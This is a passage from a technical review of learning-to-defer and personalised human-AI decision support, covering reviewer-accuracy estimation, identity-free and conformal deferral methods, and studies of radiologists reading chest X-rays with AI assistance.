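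Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their method requires a clean starting set, in which the reviewer is consistently right or consistently wrong on each kind of input, and a little noise in that set can do disproportionate damage. As with Tailor and colleagues, the new reviewers were also not very different from the earlier ones, since any two reviewers who each know eight of the ten classes share at least six.

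### Estimating a reviewer's accuracy by counting

Real reviewers are inconsistent, so a system needs to account for how reliable a small sample of their decisions is. Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer, a method by Strong and colleagues, explicitly estimates the reviewer's accuracy on each class and the uncertainty of each estimate. The rejector receives these statistics instead of a summary that a neural network has learned from the reviewer's decisions.

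The estimate uses the Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Suppose that before seeing any labels we consider every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the reviewer then gets t out of n cases right, our best estimate of her accuracy and the variance of that estimate are

mean = (t + 1) / (n + 2)

variance = mean · (1 − mean) / (n + 3)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For a reviewer who gets nine out of ten melanomas right, the mean is 10/12, or 0.83, and the standard deviation is 0.10.

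| Right answers on a class | Estimated accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No labels yet | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

Two right answers out of two lead to a cautious 0.75, so a short lucky streak doesn't turn a newcomer into a star.

The starting assumption can also include what the hospital already knows. If its radiologists average 85% on some finding, it can treat a newcomer as if she had read 20 such images and got 17 right. Her estimated accuracy then becomes 26/30, or 0.87, if she gets nine of ten labelled cases right, and 22/30, or 0.73, if she gets five right. With no labelled cases, it stays at the 85% average. This handles a missing context set, which made the encoder of Tailor and colleagues stop deferring almost entirely.

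How many labels does the hospital need? It has to find out whether the reviewer is better or worse than the machine on a class, so the answer depends on the distance between them. A reasonable rule is to collect labels until that distance is twice the standard deviation of her observed accuracy. If her true accuracy is q and the machine's is a, this takes about

n = 4 · q · (1 − q) / (q − a)²

labels on that class. For the two reviewers in the earlier worked example, at 95% and 75% against a machine at 86%, the formula gives 24 labels for the strong type and 62 for the weak one. A reviewer at 90% would need 225, and one at 87% would need more than 4,500.

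The comparisons that take the most labels are also the least valuable. Misjudging a reviewer who is one point better than the machine lowers accuracy on that class by only one point, which doesn't justify collecting thousands of labels. A few dozen labels per class are enough to find the large differences. If the hospital picks its test cases at random from the archive, it will still have few labels for rare diseases, so it should pick a fixed number of cases from each class.

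### When the newcomer is unlike the earlier reviewers

A visiting doctor may have trained on different patients and have strengths that none of the permanent staff share. Adaptive systems tend to fail with such newcomers, as Strong and colleagues found in their rerun.

The same five researchers later reworked and retitled their paper. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, which appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, traces the failure to the design of the encoder. The encoder receives information about each class in a fixed position. If position 3 stands for melanoma and several training reviewers were good at melanoma, the rejector can learn to defer when position 3 has a high value and the image looks like a melanoma. This works for a new melanoma specialist. But if no training reviewer was good at vascular lesions, the rejector never learned what a high value in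 the vascular lesion position means, because it learned a separate rule for each disease instead of a general rule about strong reviewers.

The general rule doesn't depend on what the diseases are called. If we swapped the names "melanoma" and "vascular lesion" in the true answers, the machine's outputs and the reviewer's decisions, the best deferral decision for each image would stay the same. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* proves that the ideal rejector has this property and that the standard adaptive encoder in general lacks it.

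The remedy is to hide the names from the rejector. It receives six numbers:

- the machine's confidence in its own top answer, and its confidence in the class that the reviewer is best at;
- the mean and variance of the reviewer's estimated accuracy on the machine's top answer;
- the mean and variance of her estimated accuracy on her best class.

Suppose the machine gives an image a 60% chance of being a melanoma and a 2% chance of being a vascular lesion. The reviewer got nine of ten melanomas right and all ten vascular lesions, which are her best class. The six numbers are then 0.60 and 0.02, 0.83 and 0.011, and 0.92 and 0.006. A specialist in another disease with the same record would have the same six numbers, so what the rejector learns from one specialist applies to the next.

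The identity-free method also needs fewer reviewer decisions for training. It uses only the context sets, whereas the standard adaptive method needs each reviewer's decision on every training case. For the blood cell images, each reviewer supplied 120 decisions for a training set of 11,959. The method rewards deferral on a training case when the true answer is the class the reviewer seems best at. It bases the size of the reward on a cautious estimate of her accuracy, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Without the cautious estimate, the system deferred too often.

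The comparison used simulated reviewers for medical images and real people for photographs with added noise. The scores below are team accuracies averaged over all deferral rates, for reviewers whose accuracy varied strongly between classes.

| Images | Newcomers | Identity-free | Adaptive, attention | Adaptive, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | like earlier reviewers | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
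| Skin lesions | unlike them | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Blood cells | like earlier reviewers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Blood cells | unlike them | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Photographs, real people | unlike them | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The identity-free method lost one to three points when the newcomers were unfamiliar, and the older methods lost three to five. All the methods performed about equally well with reviewers whose accuracy was steadier. The row with real people is the most valuable, and the margin there over the better of the two older methods is three points. As in the earlier rerun, the system could choose among several reviewers, so a clinic with one doctor on duty should expect a smaller gain.

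Keeping only one accuracy per class hides variation within the class. A radiologist who reads sharp images of a tumour well and blurred ones badly gets a middling score for both. The proof also covers only a consistent renaming of the classes. A new reviewer can differ in other ways, for instance by confusing two diseases that no earlier reviewer confused.

### Adding a reviewer without any training

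Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, dropped the trained rejector. Their method starts from an existing classifier and uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible answers. The method measures how unlikely the classifier rated the true answer in each of a set of cases with known answers. It then uses these measurements to set a cutoff so that, on new cases of the same kind, the set of plausible answers contains the true one at least, say, 95% of the time.

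If the set of possible answers for a new image has only one member, the system gives that answer. If it has several, the image goes to the reviewer who is best at telling them apart. Bary and colleagues call this ability segregativity. They measure it as the share of correct answers among the reviewer's past decisions where both the true answer and her own are in the set.

For example, the set might be melanoma or mole, and a reviewer might have judged 20 cases of each. Of the 20 melanomas, she called 17 melanoma, two mole and one something else. Of the 20 moles, she called 18 mole, one melanoma and one something else. Her score excludes the two "something else" answers, so it is 35 out of 38, or 0.92. A colleague who is very bad at diagnosing every other disease can still be assigned the case if he rarely confuses these two.

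A new reviewer needs only a record of past decisions, which the hospital can add or remove without retraining anything. For each reviewer, Bary and colleagues used 140 labels for skin lesions (20 for each of seven classes) and 800 for CIFAR-10 (80 for each of ten). Accuracy levelled off at about 800 labels on CIFAR-10 and around 70 on skin lesions, where they doubled the number to be safe. They also needed 700 labels per reviewer to choose the cutoff, so the first system needs 840 in total for skin lesions and 1,500 for CIFAR-10.

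They compared the conformal method with trained systems that used 8,000 labels per reviewer for skin lesions and 50,000 for photographs. On skin lesions, it reached 89.6% to 90.8%, depending on the image model, and beat every trained system with two of the three models. On photographs, it reached 99.2% to 99.5%, against 99.6% for the best trained system. It deferred 49% to 64% of the photographs, while the trained systems deferred all of them. The conformal method took seconds to set up, while the other systems took from about 10 minutes to 42 minutes to train.

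A trained system does overtake it given enough data. Bary and colleagues estimated that the strongest type of trained system needs at least 11,400 labels per reviewer on the photographs to be reliably better if it starts from a finished classifier, and at least 17,200 if it starts from nothing. Their headline saving of 91.3% is relative to the larger number, and the saving relative to the smaller one is 87%. Even 11,400 labels is far more than most doctors would be willing to provide.

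The method has a more serious weakness for a clinic with one reviewer on duty. It decides whether to defer using only the machine's uncertainty, and uses the reviewers' records only to choose which of them gets the case. With one reviewer available, the records have no effect, so a weak reviewer receives the same cases as a strong one unless the clinic selects a new cutoff for each person, which would take many more labels. In this setting the method is close to the older approach that Chow analysed.

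It also assumes that a reviewer is equally good on all cases of a class. Bary and colleagues give dialect in hate speech as a counterexample, and the two moderators simulated by Mozannar and Sontag differed in their accuracy by dialect. Hateful, offensive and harmless tweets occur in every dialect, so counting right answers by class would hide most of the difference between those moderators. A platform could count by dialect and class together, but it would have twice as many accuracies to estimate from the same number of labels.

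Bary and colleagues argue from their results that accuracy by class is good enough in many practical settings. Their experiments are not strong enough evidence for that claim. The skin lesion reviewers were simulated, and the human decisions on training photographs were drawn at random from a record of how often people confuse each pair of classes. Data generated class by class will suit the method they were testing, which also relies on classes.

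### Labels for the first system, labels for the newcomer, and retraining

A method may be called "efficient" for reducing any of three costs: the reviewers' labels a hospital must pay for before the first system can run, the labels it pays for whenever a new reviewer joins, and the retraining that a new reviewer may require. The methods differ a good deal in which of these they reduce.

| Method | Reviewers' labels for the first system | Labels for a newcomer | Retraining for a newcomer |
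|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model of the reviewer | Pooled decisions of many people | 100 to 250 | Reviewer model, classifier and rejector |
| Predicted labels, one reviewer at a time | A few per class | A few per class | Skill predictor, classifier and rejector |
| Adaptive policy | Decisions on the whole training set | 50 to 140 | None |
| Adaptive policy with pseudo-labels | 20 to 100 per reviewer | 50 | None |
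| Identity-free deferral | One context set per reviewer | One context set | None |
| Conformal method | 840 to 1,500 per reviewer | 140 to 800 | None |

The numbers come from different experiments, mostly with simulated reviewers, and a real hospital should expect to need more labels. Still, it is fairly clear that retraining for each newcomer is now avoidable, and that pseudo-labels and identity-free training remove the need for most of the labels for the first system, which used to be by far the largest labelling requirement. Each newcomer must still supply some labels, so a hospital with high turnover should care most about the column for newcomer labels. A hospital building its first system for a stable team should look at the column before it.

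Collecting labels from a new reviewer need not take much work. A hospital can give every new doctor the same set of old cases, so it has to establish the correct answers only once, and clinicians in some specialties already take tests of this kind. Fifty images are a modest request, but it would be hard to persuade a locum who is staying two weeks to label eight hundred.

A hospital could also collect no labels in advance and update the policy after every case, as the algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* does. The algorithm allows reviewers to come and go, and it learns only from the decision of whoever handled the case. The paper proves a limit on the algorithm's regret, which is its extra loss compared with the best policy chosen in hindsight. Over T cases, the limit grows in proportion to T to the power of 2/3, and it also rises with the number of distinct reviewers.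 Halving the limit on extra loss per case therefore takes eight times as many cases, or four times as many under more favourable assumptions about noise.

This arrangement still needs labels, because somebody has to find out whether each decision was right. A content platform may learn that from appeals within days, but a clinic may have to wait for a biopsy or for the patient to come back. In the meantime, the extra mistakes affect real patients, unlike mistakes on a test set.

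Another advantage of labels collected in advance is that they describe the reviewer, not the machine. When a better classifier arrives, Bary and colleagues can replace the old one and recalibrate using the same records of past decisions. An adaptive policy would need retraining, but it could use the labels the hospital already has. The doctors would have to take a new test only if their own accuracy had changed.

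## A trial of personalised assistance with 80 people

Most of the evidence on fitting a policy to one person comes from simulated reviewers or from decisions recorded long before the policy existed. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared personal and population policies while people were using the system. Eighty people answered multiple-choice questions and another 45 identified animals in photographs.

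The person makes every decision in this system, so there is no deferral. The policy only chooses what help to show first, such as a machine's answer, other people's opinions or nothing at all. A bad policy can therefore show someone misleading help or leave out useful help, but it can't take a case away from a person who would have got it right.

### How the system learns what helps

The system starts out knowing nothing about the person and learns while she works:

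1. When a case arrives, the system estimates how likely this person is to get it wrong under each form of help. At the start, every estimate is 50%.
2. It shows the form of help with the lowest estimated error.
3. She answers, and the system checks whether she was right.
4. It adds the result to her record and revises its estimates for similar cases.

If r_a(x) is a reviewer's chance of being wrong on case x with help a, the best policy picks the a with the smallest r_a(x). The deferral rule also compares chances of error, but between two deciders instead of several forms of help.

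The system can't observe r_a(x) directly, so it has to estimate it from a short record. Bhatt and colleagues tried two methods. The nearest-neighbour version looks up the eight most similar cases she has already answered. If she made one mistake on the five where she saw the machine's answer, and two on the three where she had no help, the estimated error rates are 20% and 67%, so the system shows her the machine's answer. It picks the help at random for the first 25 cases and occasionally afterwards, because otherwise it would have no data on forms of help it hadn't tried. The linear version assumes that her error rate changes steadily from one kind of case to another, and favours forms of help it has rarely tried on similar cases.

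The population policy chose the help for each case by a majority vote of ten learned policies.

Each person judged 100 photographs or answered 60 questions, about as many as people in pilot studies could do in 20 to 40 minutes. After each answer, they learned whether they and the help had each been right. Each policy had five people for the photographs and ten for the questions. The table gives accuracy over the last ten cases, in per cent, with the spread across people.

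| Policy | Photographs | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 32 ± 13 | 49 ± 14 |
| Always the machine's answer | 50 ± 11 | 78 ± 14 |
| Always other people's opinions | 68 ± 7 | not offered |
| Population policy | 34 ± 8 | 67 ± 19 |
| Personal policy, linear | 78 ± 15 | 75 ± 11 |
| Personal policy, nearest neighbours | 90 ± 6 | 70 ± 5 |

Counting only the last ten cases makes the personal policies look slightly better than they are, because it leaves out mistakes people made while the system was still experimenting. Those mistakes would also matter in a clinic.

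### Photographs on which everyone needed the same help

Because of how the researchers built the task, the lead of 56 percentage points over the population policy does not count as a success for personalisation.

Bhatt and colleagues distorted the photographs of cats, deer, horses and frogs so badly that people could hardly recognise the animals, and left the birds clear. The simulated machine was always right about cats and deer and always wrong about the rest. The opinions of about fifty earlier annotators were informative only for horses and frogs. So the best policy for every participant was to show the machine's answer for cats and deer and the opinions for horses and frogs. They acknowledge that each image in this task has an optimal form of help.

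A good population policy should therefore have matched the personal ones, but this one did about as badly as no help. The recorded cost of its help was zero, so it showed no help in the last ten photographs. The 56-point margin was therefore measured against a baseline that had failed.

The results on the photographs show that the online method can learn a useful policy from scratch within 100 cases, at least when the right help makes a very large difference. The best policy would show help on 80% of photographs, and the two personal policies showed it on 76% and 88%.

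### No clear gain on the questions

The questions were a fairer test, because people really do know different things. There were fifteen questions each on elementary mathematics, high-school biology, high-school computer science and US foreign policy. The only help available was a language model's answer.

Here, Bhatt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in error between either personal policy and the simple rule of always showing the model's answer. The personal policies showed the answer less often, on 50% of the last questions for the linear version and 70% for nearest neighbours. This is useful if each answer costs money or if people rely on the model too much.

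The personal policies scored eight and three points higher than the population policy. With ten people per policy, neither difference is strong evidence of a real advantage. If the spreads in the table are standard deviations, the eight-point difference has a standard error of about seven points. Detecting a true eight-point difference four times out of five would take around 60 people per policy.

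Bhatt and colleagues cite the smaller spread under the nearest-neighbour policy, 5 points against 19, as a benefit of personalisation. But on a test of only ten questions, luck alone would spread scores by about 14 points if everyone had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. A spread of 5 is less than luck would normally produce, so it is probably weak evidence of how evenly the policy served people.

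The paper also shows six participants who ended up with the same error rate under visibly different policies, and concludes that the system had captured each person's strengths and weaknesses. That may be true, but 60 questions divided among four topics and two forms of help leave only seven or eight answers for each combination. The difference between two accuracies measured on so few answers has a standard error of about 24 percentage points, so some of the differences between the six policies must be noise.

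### Who gained in the simulations

To find out who should benefit, Bhatt and colleagues first measured the error rates of twenty people, ten for each task, and built simulated people with the same rates. They then sorted them into three profiles. People with an "invariant" profile did about equally well under every form of help. Those with a "strictly better" profile had one form of help that was best or tied for best on every topic, though that form differed from person to person. Those with a "varying" profile needed different help on different topics.

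The next table shows how many percentage points each policy's error was above the best possible for the simulated question-answerers.

| Policy | Invariant | Strictly better | Varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| Always the language model | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Population policy | 0 | 19 | 12 |
| Personal policy, linear | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Personal policy, nearest neighbours | 1 | 5 | 5 |

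The invariant group gained nothing, as expected. The nearest-neighbour policy gained 14 points over the population policy for the strictly better group but only 7 for the varying group. The simulations with photographs gave a similar result, 12 points against 7. This is surprising because people in the strictly better group don't need help matched to each topic. The system only has to learn whether to show them the model.

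One simulated person shows how this happens. With the language model, her error rate was between 0% and 30% on every topic. Without it, her error rate was 30% on two topics and 90% on the other two. The population policy withheld the model on about half of her questions, and her overall error rate was 35%. The nearest-neighbour policy cut it to 12%, and always showing the model would have cut it to 9%. For another simulated person, whose needs varied by topic, the population policy happened to fit perfectly and beat both personal policies.

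The system also needs more cases when it has more forms of help to choose from, because it has to try each one on each kind of case to learn whether it works. In a further simulation with five forms of help for the photographs, the nearest-neighbour policy's error rate was 19% after 50 cases, 14% after 100 and 11% after 250.

### An old model, and people who knew when to ignore it

The language model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 from 2022. On the questions people saw, it was right 89% of the time in biology, 87% in foreign policy, 91% in computer science and 29% in mathematics. The researchers deliberately made its accuracy in mathematics low so that the model would be no use in one topic.

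A current model would get nearly all of these school-level questions right, which would leave nothing to personalise. The result is therefore relevant to harder work, where a tool is still good at some kinds of case and bad at others. It isn't evidence about whether today's models need personal policies on questions at this level.

The policy of always showing the model did so well, even though the model was very bad at mathematics, because people noticed this weakness. They saw after every question whether the model had been right, and one participant reported refusing to agree with it on mathematics while "heavily relying on it for everything else". This person had in effect worked out a personal policy without the system's help.

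Not everyone managed this, and some people wrote that they had trusted the model too much or that it had made them doubt their own answers. Bhatt and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the model when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong. People who did so more often had lower error rates (correlations of −0.47 and −0.59 for the two personal policies). Part of this correlation is automatic, because agreeing with the model when it is right means giving a correct answer.

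A reviewer in a deferral system can't correct a bad allocation by ignoring it. Tailoring could therefore matter more for deferral than it did in this trial, but we can't estimate how much more from the trial's results.

### Matching skills or avoiding one weak worker

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does allocate decisions, sending each case either to the machine or to one of several named workers. The system learns from ordinary records of who handled a case, what they decided and how it turned out.

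Such records don't show what would have happened if someone else had handled the case. The method corrects for this by weighting past results. Suppose a company used to assign cases at random among five workers, and a new policy would send all cases of some type to Worker 2. To estimate the new policy's reward on that type, the method gives Worker 2's past results on it a weight of five and the other workers' results a weight of zero. It then adjusts the policy to maximise the estimated reward.

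The test with real decisions used 1,000 passages from biomedical journals. Five crowdworkers had each labelled all of them, so the researchers could look up any worker's decision on any passage. The workers were right on 82%, 93%, 89%, 90% and 64% of the passages. The team earned one point for each correct decision on a test set of 300 passages, 30% of the total.

The team scored 270.4 with personalisation and 250.3 without it, a statistically significant gain of nearly seven percentage points. The workers also scored 250.3 without the machine. The personalised policy sent no cases to Worker 5. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that this happened in every repetition.

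Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to knowing "who is better at what". But the policy without personalisation picked its workers at random, so it gave Worker 5 a fifth of the cases. The last three rows below are calculated from the workers' overall accuracies. They show what much cruder rules would have scored, assuming the test passages were typical.

| Who decides | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|
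| Machine only | 231.2 |
| Any of the five workers, at random | 250.3 |
| Personalised policy | 270.4 |
| Workers 1 to 4, at random | 265.5 |
| Workers 2 to 4, at random | 272.0 |
| Worker 2 only | 279.0 |

Dropping Worker 5 accounts for about 15 of the 20 additional correct decisions. Dropping Worker 1 as well would have done slightly better than the personalised policy, and giving every passage to Worker 2 would have produced almost nine more correct decisions than that policy. None of these rules depends on the content of a passage. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that matching skills to cases helped, though some matching may have taken place.

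Gao and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. In one kind of simulation, three workers were right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time on every type of case, so there were no specialised skills to match cases to. Personalisation raised the reward by 4% on a set of images and by 9% on a set of texts. In the other kind, the workers' accuracy varied from case to case, and the gains were 0.5% and 0.9%. Only the 9% gain was statistically significant.

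Screening out a weak reviewer takes much less tailoring than matching, because it requires only each person's overall accuracy, not their accuracy on each kind of case. By the earlier rule of thumb for counting labels, about 55 cases with known answers would show that Worker 5, at 64%, is worse than the machine, at 77%. Making the same comparison for each of ten kinds of case would take about ten times as many. A manager who knew that Worker 5 was weak might also prefer to offer training.

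Screening can't help with reviewers like the two in the worked example, who were equally good overall. It also tends to overload the best people. Worker 2 can't review every case, and Gao and colleagues suggest giving the system a larger penalty for using such a person's decisions, so that it sends some cases to others.

With a single reviewer on duty, the only alternative to Worker 5 is the machine. If the five workers took equal turns and the machine took over Worker 5's cases, accuracy would rise from 83.6% to 86.2%, by the gain formula with only one type of case. This 2.6-point gain is well below the seven points that Gao and colleagues found when their system could choose among all five workers.

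The gain also depends on the penalty for each decision given to a human. When the penalty was a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, personalisation added 5.5 points to the total instead of 20. At three tenths, the system left nearly every decision to the machine, so it no longer mattered which worker was good at what.

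## Differences among radiologists reading chest X-rays

Most of the gain from personalisation among Gao and Saar-Tsechansky's five crowdworkers came from avoiding the weakest one. Radiologists might differ less because they have years of training. A group of economists and computer scientists tested this on a large scale by having professional radiologists read old chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions.

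Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. Of the 140, 107 worked for companies that read images remotely. Each read 60 cases, half with the AI system's probabilities on screen and half without. The other 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group and read the same 60 cases four times, at least two weeks apart, once with each combination of AI or no AI and clinical history or no clinical history. The correct answer was the average probability given by five experienced chest specialists, and a radiologist's error was the distance from that average on a scale from 0 to 100.

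The AI system here only advised radiologists and never took over a case. The readings without AI still provide the information a deferral policy requires, because they show how well each radiologist performs alone.

### How much the radiologists differed

Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, but the middle half were within 2 points of one another. The least sensitive radiologist reported 20% of the findings present and the most sensitive 93%, with the middle half spanning 15 percentage points. False alarms varied less, with individual radiologists correctly leaving out between 82% and 99% of absent findings.

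The effect of AI also varied among radiologists. Across all findings, it reduced one radiologist's error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

Radiologists at the extremes differ greatly, while those in the middle differ modestly. Fitting a policy to each radiologist would therefore make little difference in a department of typical radiologists, but it would matter much more in a department with an outlier.

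### Separating skill from luck

With only thirty cases, part of any radiologist's score is luck. Yu and colleagues corrected for this with a method called empirical Bayes, and the ranges above include that correction.

An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a group of radiologists is right 80% of the time on average, each has read 30 cases, and their scores have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. If they were all equally good, chance alone would still produce a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 points. Variances add up, so the variance due to real skill is 81 − 53.3 = 27.7, which is 34% of the total. The best estimate of one radiologist's accuracy is then

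estimate = group average + 0.34 · (her score − group average)

We estimate 83.4% for a radiologist who scored 90%, and 76.6% for one who scored 70%. If both read another 30 cases, we should expect them to score about that, even though neither has changed. This regression to the mean happens because people at the top of a ranking tend to be both good and lucky, and only their skill carries over to the next test.

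A policy fitted to raw scores would therefore exaggerate everyone's strengths and weaknesses. It would send the radiologist who scored 90% cases that a machine with 86% accuracy should have kept. The earlier Beta estimate, which includes the hospital's average, guards against the same mistake. Empirical Bayes also calculates from the data how strongly to pull each score towards the average.

Regression to the mean also makes AI look most useful to the weakest readers. A radiologist who did badly without AI because of bad luck will probably do better the next time, even without AI. When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided error and their benefit from AI on the same cases, each additional point of unaided error seemed to add 0.36 points of benefit, and the most accurate group appeared to get 1.1 points worse with AI. When they measured unaided error on one set of cases and benefit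 on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant, and the most accurate group's loss shrank to 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

They also derived the size of the illusion. Let V be the variance of the radiologists' true unaided errors, N the variance due to luck, and C the true covariance between unaided error and benefit. Before any correction for noise, the slope one finds by using the same cases twice is

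(C + N) / (V + N)

If AI helps everyone equally, C and the true slope are both zero, but the measured slope is N / (V + N). With the invented example's proportions of luck and skill, that would be 0.66.

### What a hospital could know in advance

Testing every radiologist takes time, so a hospital would prefer to predict from a CV who will benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues tested whether years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools predicted the benefit for the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey. A model combining all three split them into a group predicted to benefit more and a group predicted to benefit less. Error fell by 0.07 points in the first group and 0.09 in the second, so the model failed to identify who would benefit more. Sorting the radiologists by their estimated benefit, which nobody can do in advance, gave one group whose error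 fell by 0.47 points and another whose error rose by 0.36.

Radiologists who had small errors when they worked alone also had small errors on other cases that they read with AI, a less prominent result that matters more for deferral. The average error with AI was 8.0 points in the group that was best without it and 14.9 in the group that was worst. The relationship held for 12 of the 15 findings. The exceptions were atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), pneumothorax (air around a lung) and shoulder fracture. Skill is therefore fairly stable from one set of cases to another, so a test on old cases can measure it. No one could predict the benefit from advice, but a system that hands cases over without advice doesn't need that prediction.

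But stable skill alone doesn't justify fitting a policy to each kind of case. A radiologist who is good at finding fractures may be good at everything, and then screening radiologists by overall accuracy would be enough.

The AI system's accuracy on each case mattered more than which radiologist was reading it. When the system's probability was within 20 points of the correct one, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their error rose by 17 points.

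### Where the machine ranks among the radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared the AI system with the 227 radiologists in the full experiment. They measured accuracy as the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a patient who has the finding than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They had chosen two findings in advance, airspace opacity (a cloudy area where the lung should contain air) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an unusual outline of the heart or the space around it). On these, the AI system scored 0.85 and beat 78% of the radiologists.

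The ranking varied a lot from one finding to another:

| Finding | Radiologists more accurate than the AI system |
|---|---|
| Fluid in the lung tissue | 58% |
| Pneumothorax | 57% |
| Fracture | 51% |
| Fluid around the lung | 46% |
| Airspace opacity | 31% |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 31% |
| Atelectasis | 11% |

The upper rows of the table are weaker evidence for tailoring than they appear. The AI ranks near the middle of the radiologists, which would favor tailoring, but most of these radiologists read only 15 cases with the clinical history and without AI, the condition the table describes. A finding was present in about 4% of patients on average, so a radiologist would typically see fewer than one positive case per finding. The comparison excludes those who saw none. Whether a radiologist ranks above or below the AI on pneumothorax can therefore depend on one patient.

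The ranking also depends on who wrote the answer key. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists' answers with the average reading of the other participants who had seen the clinical history, the AI system beat only 43% of the radiologists instead of 78%, although the two keys matched on 89% of the answers. Changing the key could therefore reverse a tailored policy's decisions for many of the radiologists. A hospital that builds a test from old cases should put at least as much effort into establishing the correct answers as into collecting more cases.

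### How the radiologists used the predictions

The designer of a deferral system has to choose whether to show the reviewer the AI system's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found that showing it moved radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI system's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI system didn't have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

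To explain this, they estimated how radiologists weigh the two sources of information. Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In the model,

log(odds with AI) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(odds without AI)

where the strength of the evidence is the factor by which the prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who reasons perfectly has b = d = 1. The estimates for the radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI system's evidence far too little weight relative to their own.

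Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that an opacity is present, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI system's prediction should multiply her odds by four. Her estimate should rise to 50%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to about 30%.

Underweighting good advice loses some of its benefit but would still leave a radiologist better off than having no advice. The harm came from a second error, treating the AI system's prediction as independent evidence. The radiologists were looking at the same image as the system, so they had already seen much of the information in its prediction. According to the model, this error pushed them in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. The advice helped when the system was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the system was unsure.

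AI assistance improved the average performance of 48% of the radiologists. About half would also appear to improve if the assistance made no difference to anybody, so this figure doesn't prove that AI suits half of the profession. The corrected estimates of Yu and colleagues are better evidence that the differences among radiologists are real. One possible predictor of these differences is how well radiologists judge their own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which those who judged it better gained more. A hospital could measure this, but again only by testing its radiologists.

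### An assignment policy for the average radiologist

If advice doesn't help on average, perhaps the AI system should decide some cases and radiologists the others. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the work for airspace opacity. For each level of the AI system's prediction, they estimated the average loss from wrong decisions if the system decided alone, a radiologist decided alone, or a radiologist decided after seeing the prediction. They added $10 for each case that involved a radiologist and chose the arrangement with the lowest total. They inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding.

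When a missed finding cost less than $100, the machine decided almost every case alone. As that cost rose, radiologists took more cases, but never more than 51%, and in most of those the best choice was a radiologist who did not see the machine's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, the policy with the fewest costly mistakes reduced losses and saved $4.90 per case in radiologists' time.

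This is a population policy because it is based on losses averaged over radiologists. The hospital would send a doubtful X-ray to whoever is on duty, even a radiologist who is worse than the AI system at reading such images.

Two of the researchers later studied the same problem in online fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the rest along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. Here too, people gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. This policy too sorts cases by the AI's confidence, and the agreement between such different tasks suggests that a simple rule of this kind is hard to beat by tailoring.

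### What routing gains without knowing the reader

The researchers released their data under the name Collab-CXR. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) used part of it, covering 159 radiologists and all 324 X-rays, to train and test a system that chooses among the same three arrangements for each X-ray. The system receives the image, the AI system's probability and the name of the finding, but not the identity of the radiologist who will read the case. They trained it on 259 X-rays and tested it on the other 65.

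The score is 1 minus the distance between the final probability and the correct answer (0 or 1), minus a penalty for each consultation with a radiologist. The baseline took the single arrangement that had worked best in training and applied it to every case. With no penalty, routing case by case scored about 0.025 higher than the baseline. The gain was 0.028 at a penalty of 0.02 and 0.010 at a penalty of 0.05. At penalties of 0.10 and above, both policies left every case to the machine.

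Much of that gain comes from treating the two findings differently rather than from routing individual X-rays. On cardiomediastinal abnormality, the AI system alone scored 0.768, the same as the routing system when consulting radiologists carried no charge, even though the routing system consulted them on 79% of those cases. The baseline scored only 0.743 because it had to treat both findings alike. A cruder rule would leave cardiomediastinal abnormality to the AI system and give airspace opacity to a radiologist with AI, as long as that is worth the charge. The last column below shows the average score this rule would have had across the two findings, calculated from the published scores.

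| Charge per consultation | Routing case by case | One arrangement for everything | One arrangement per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.782 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
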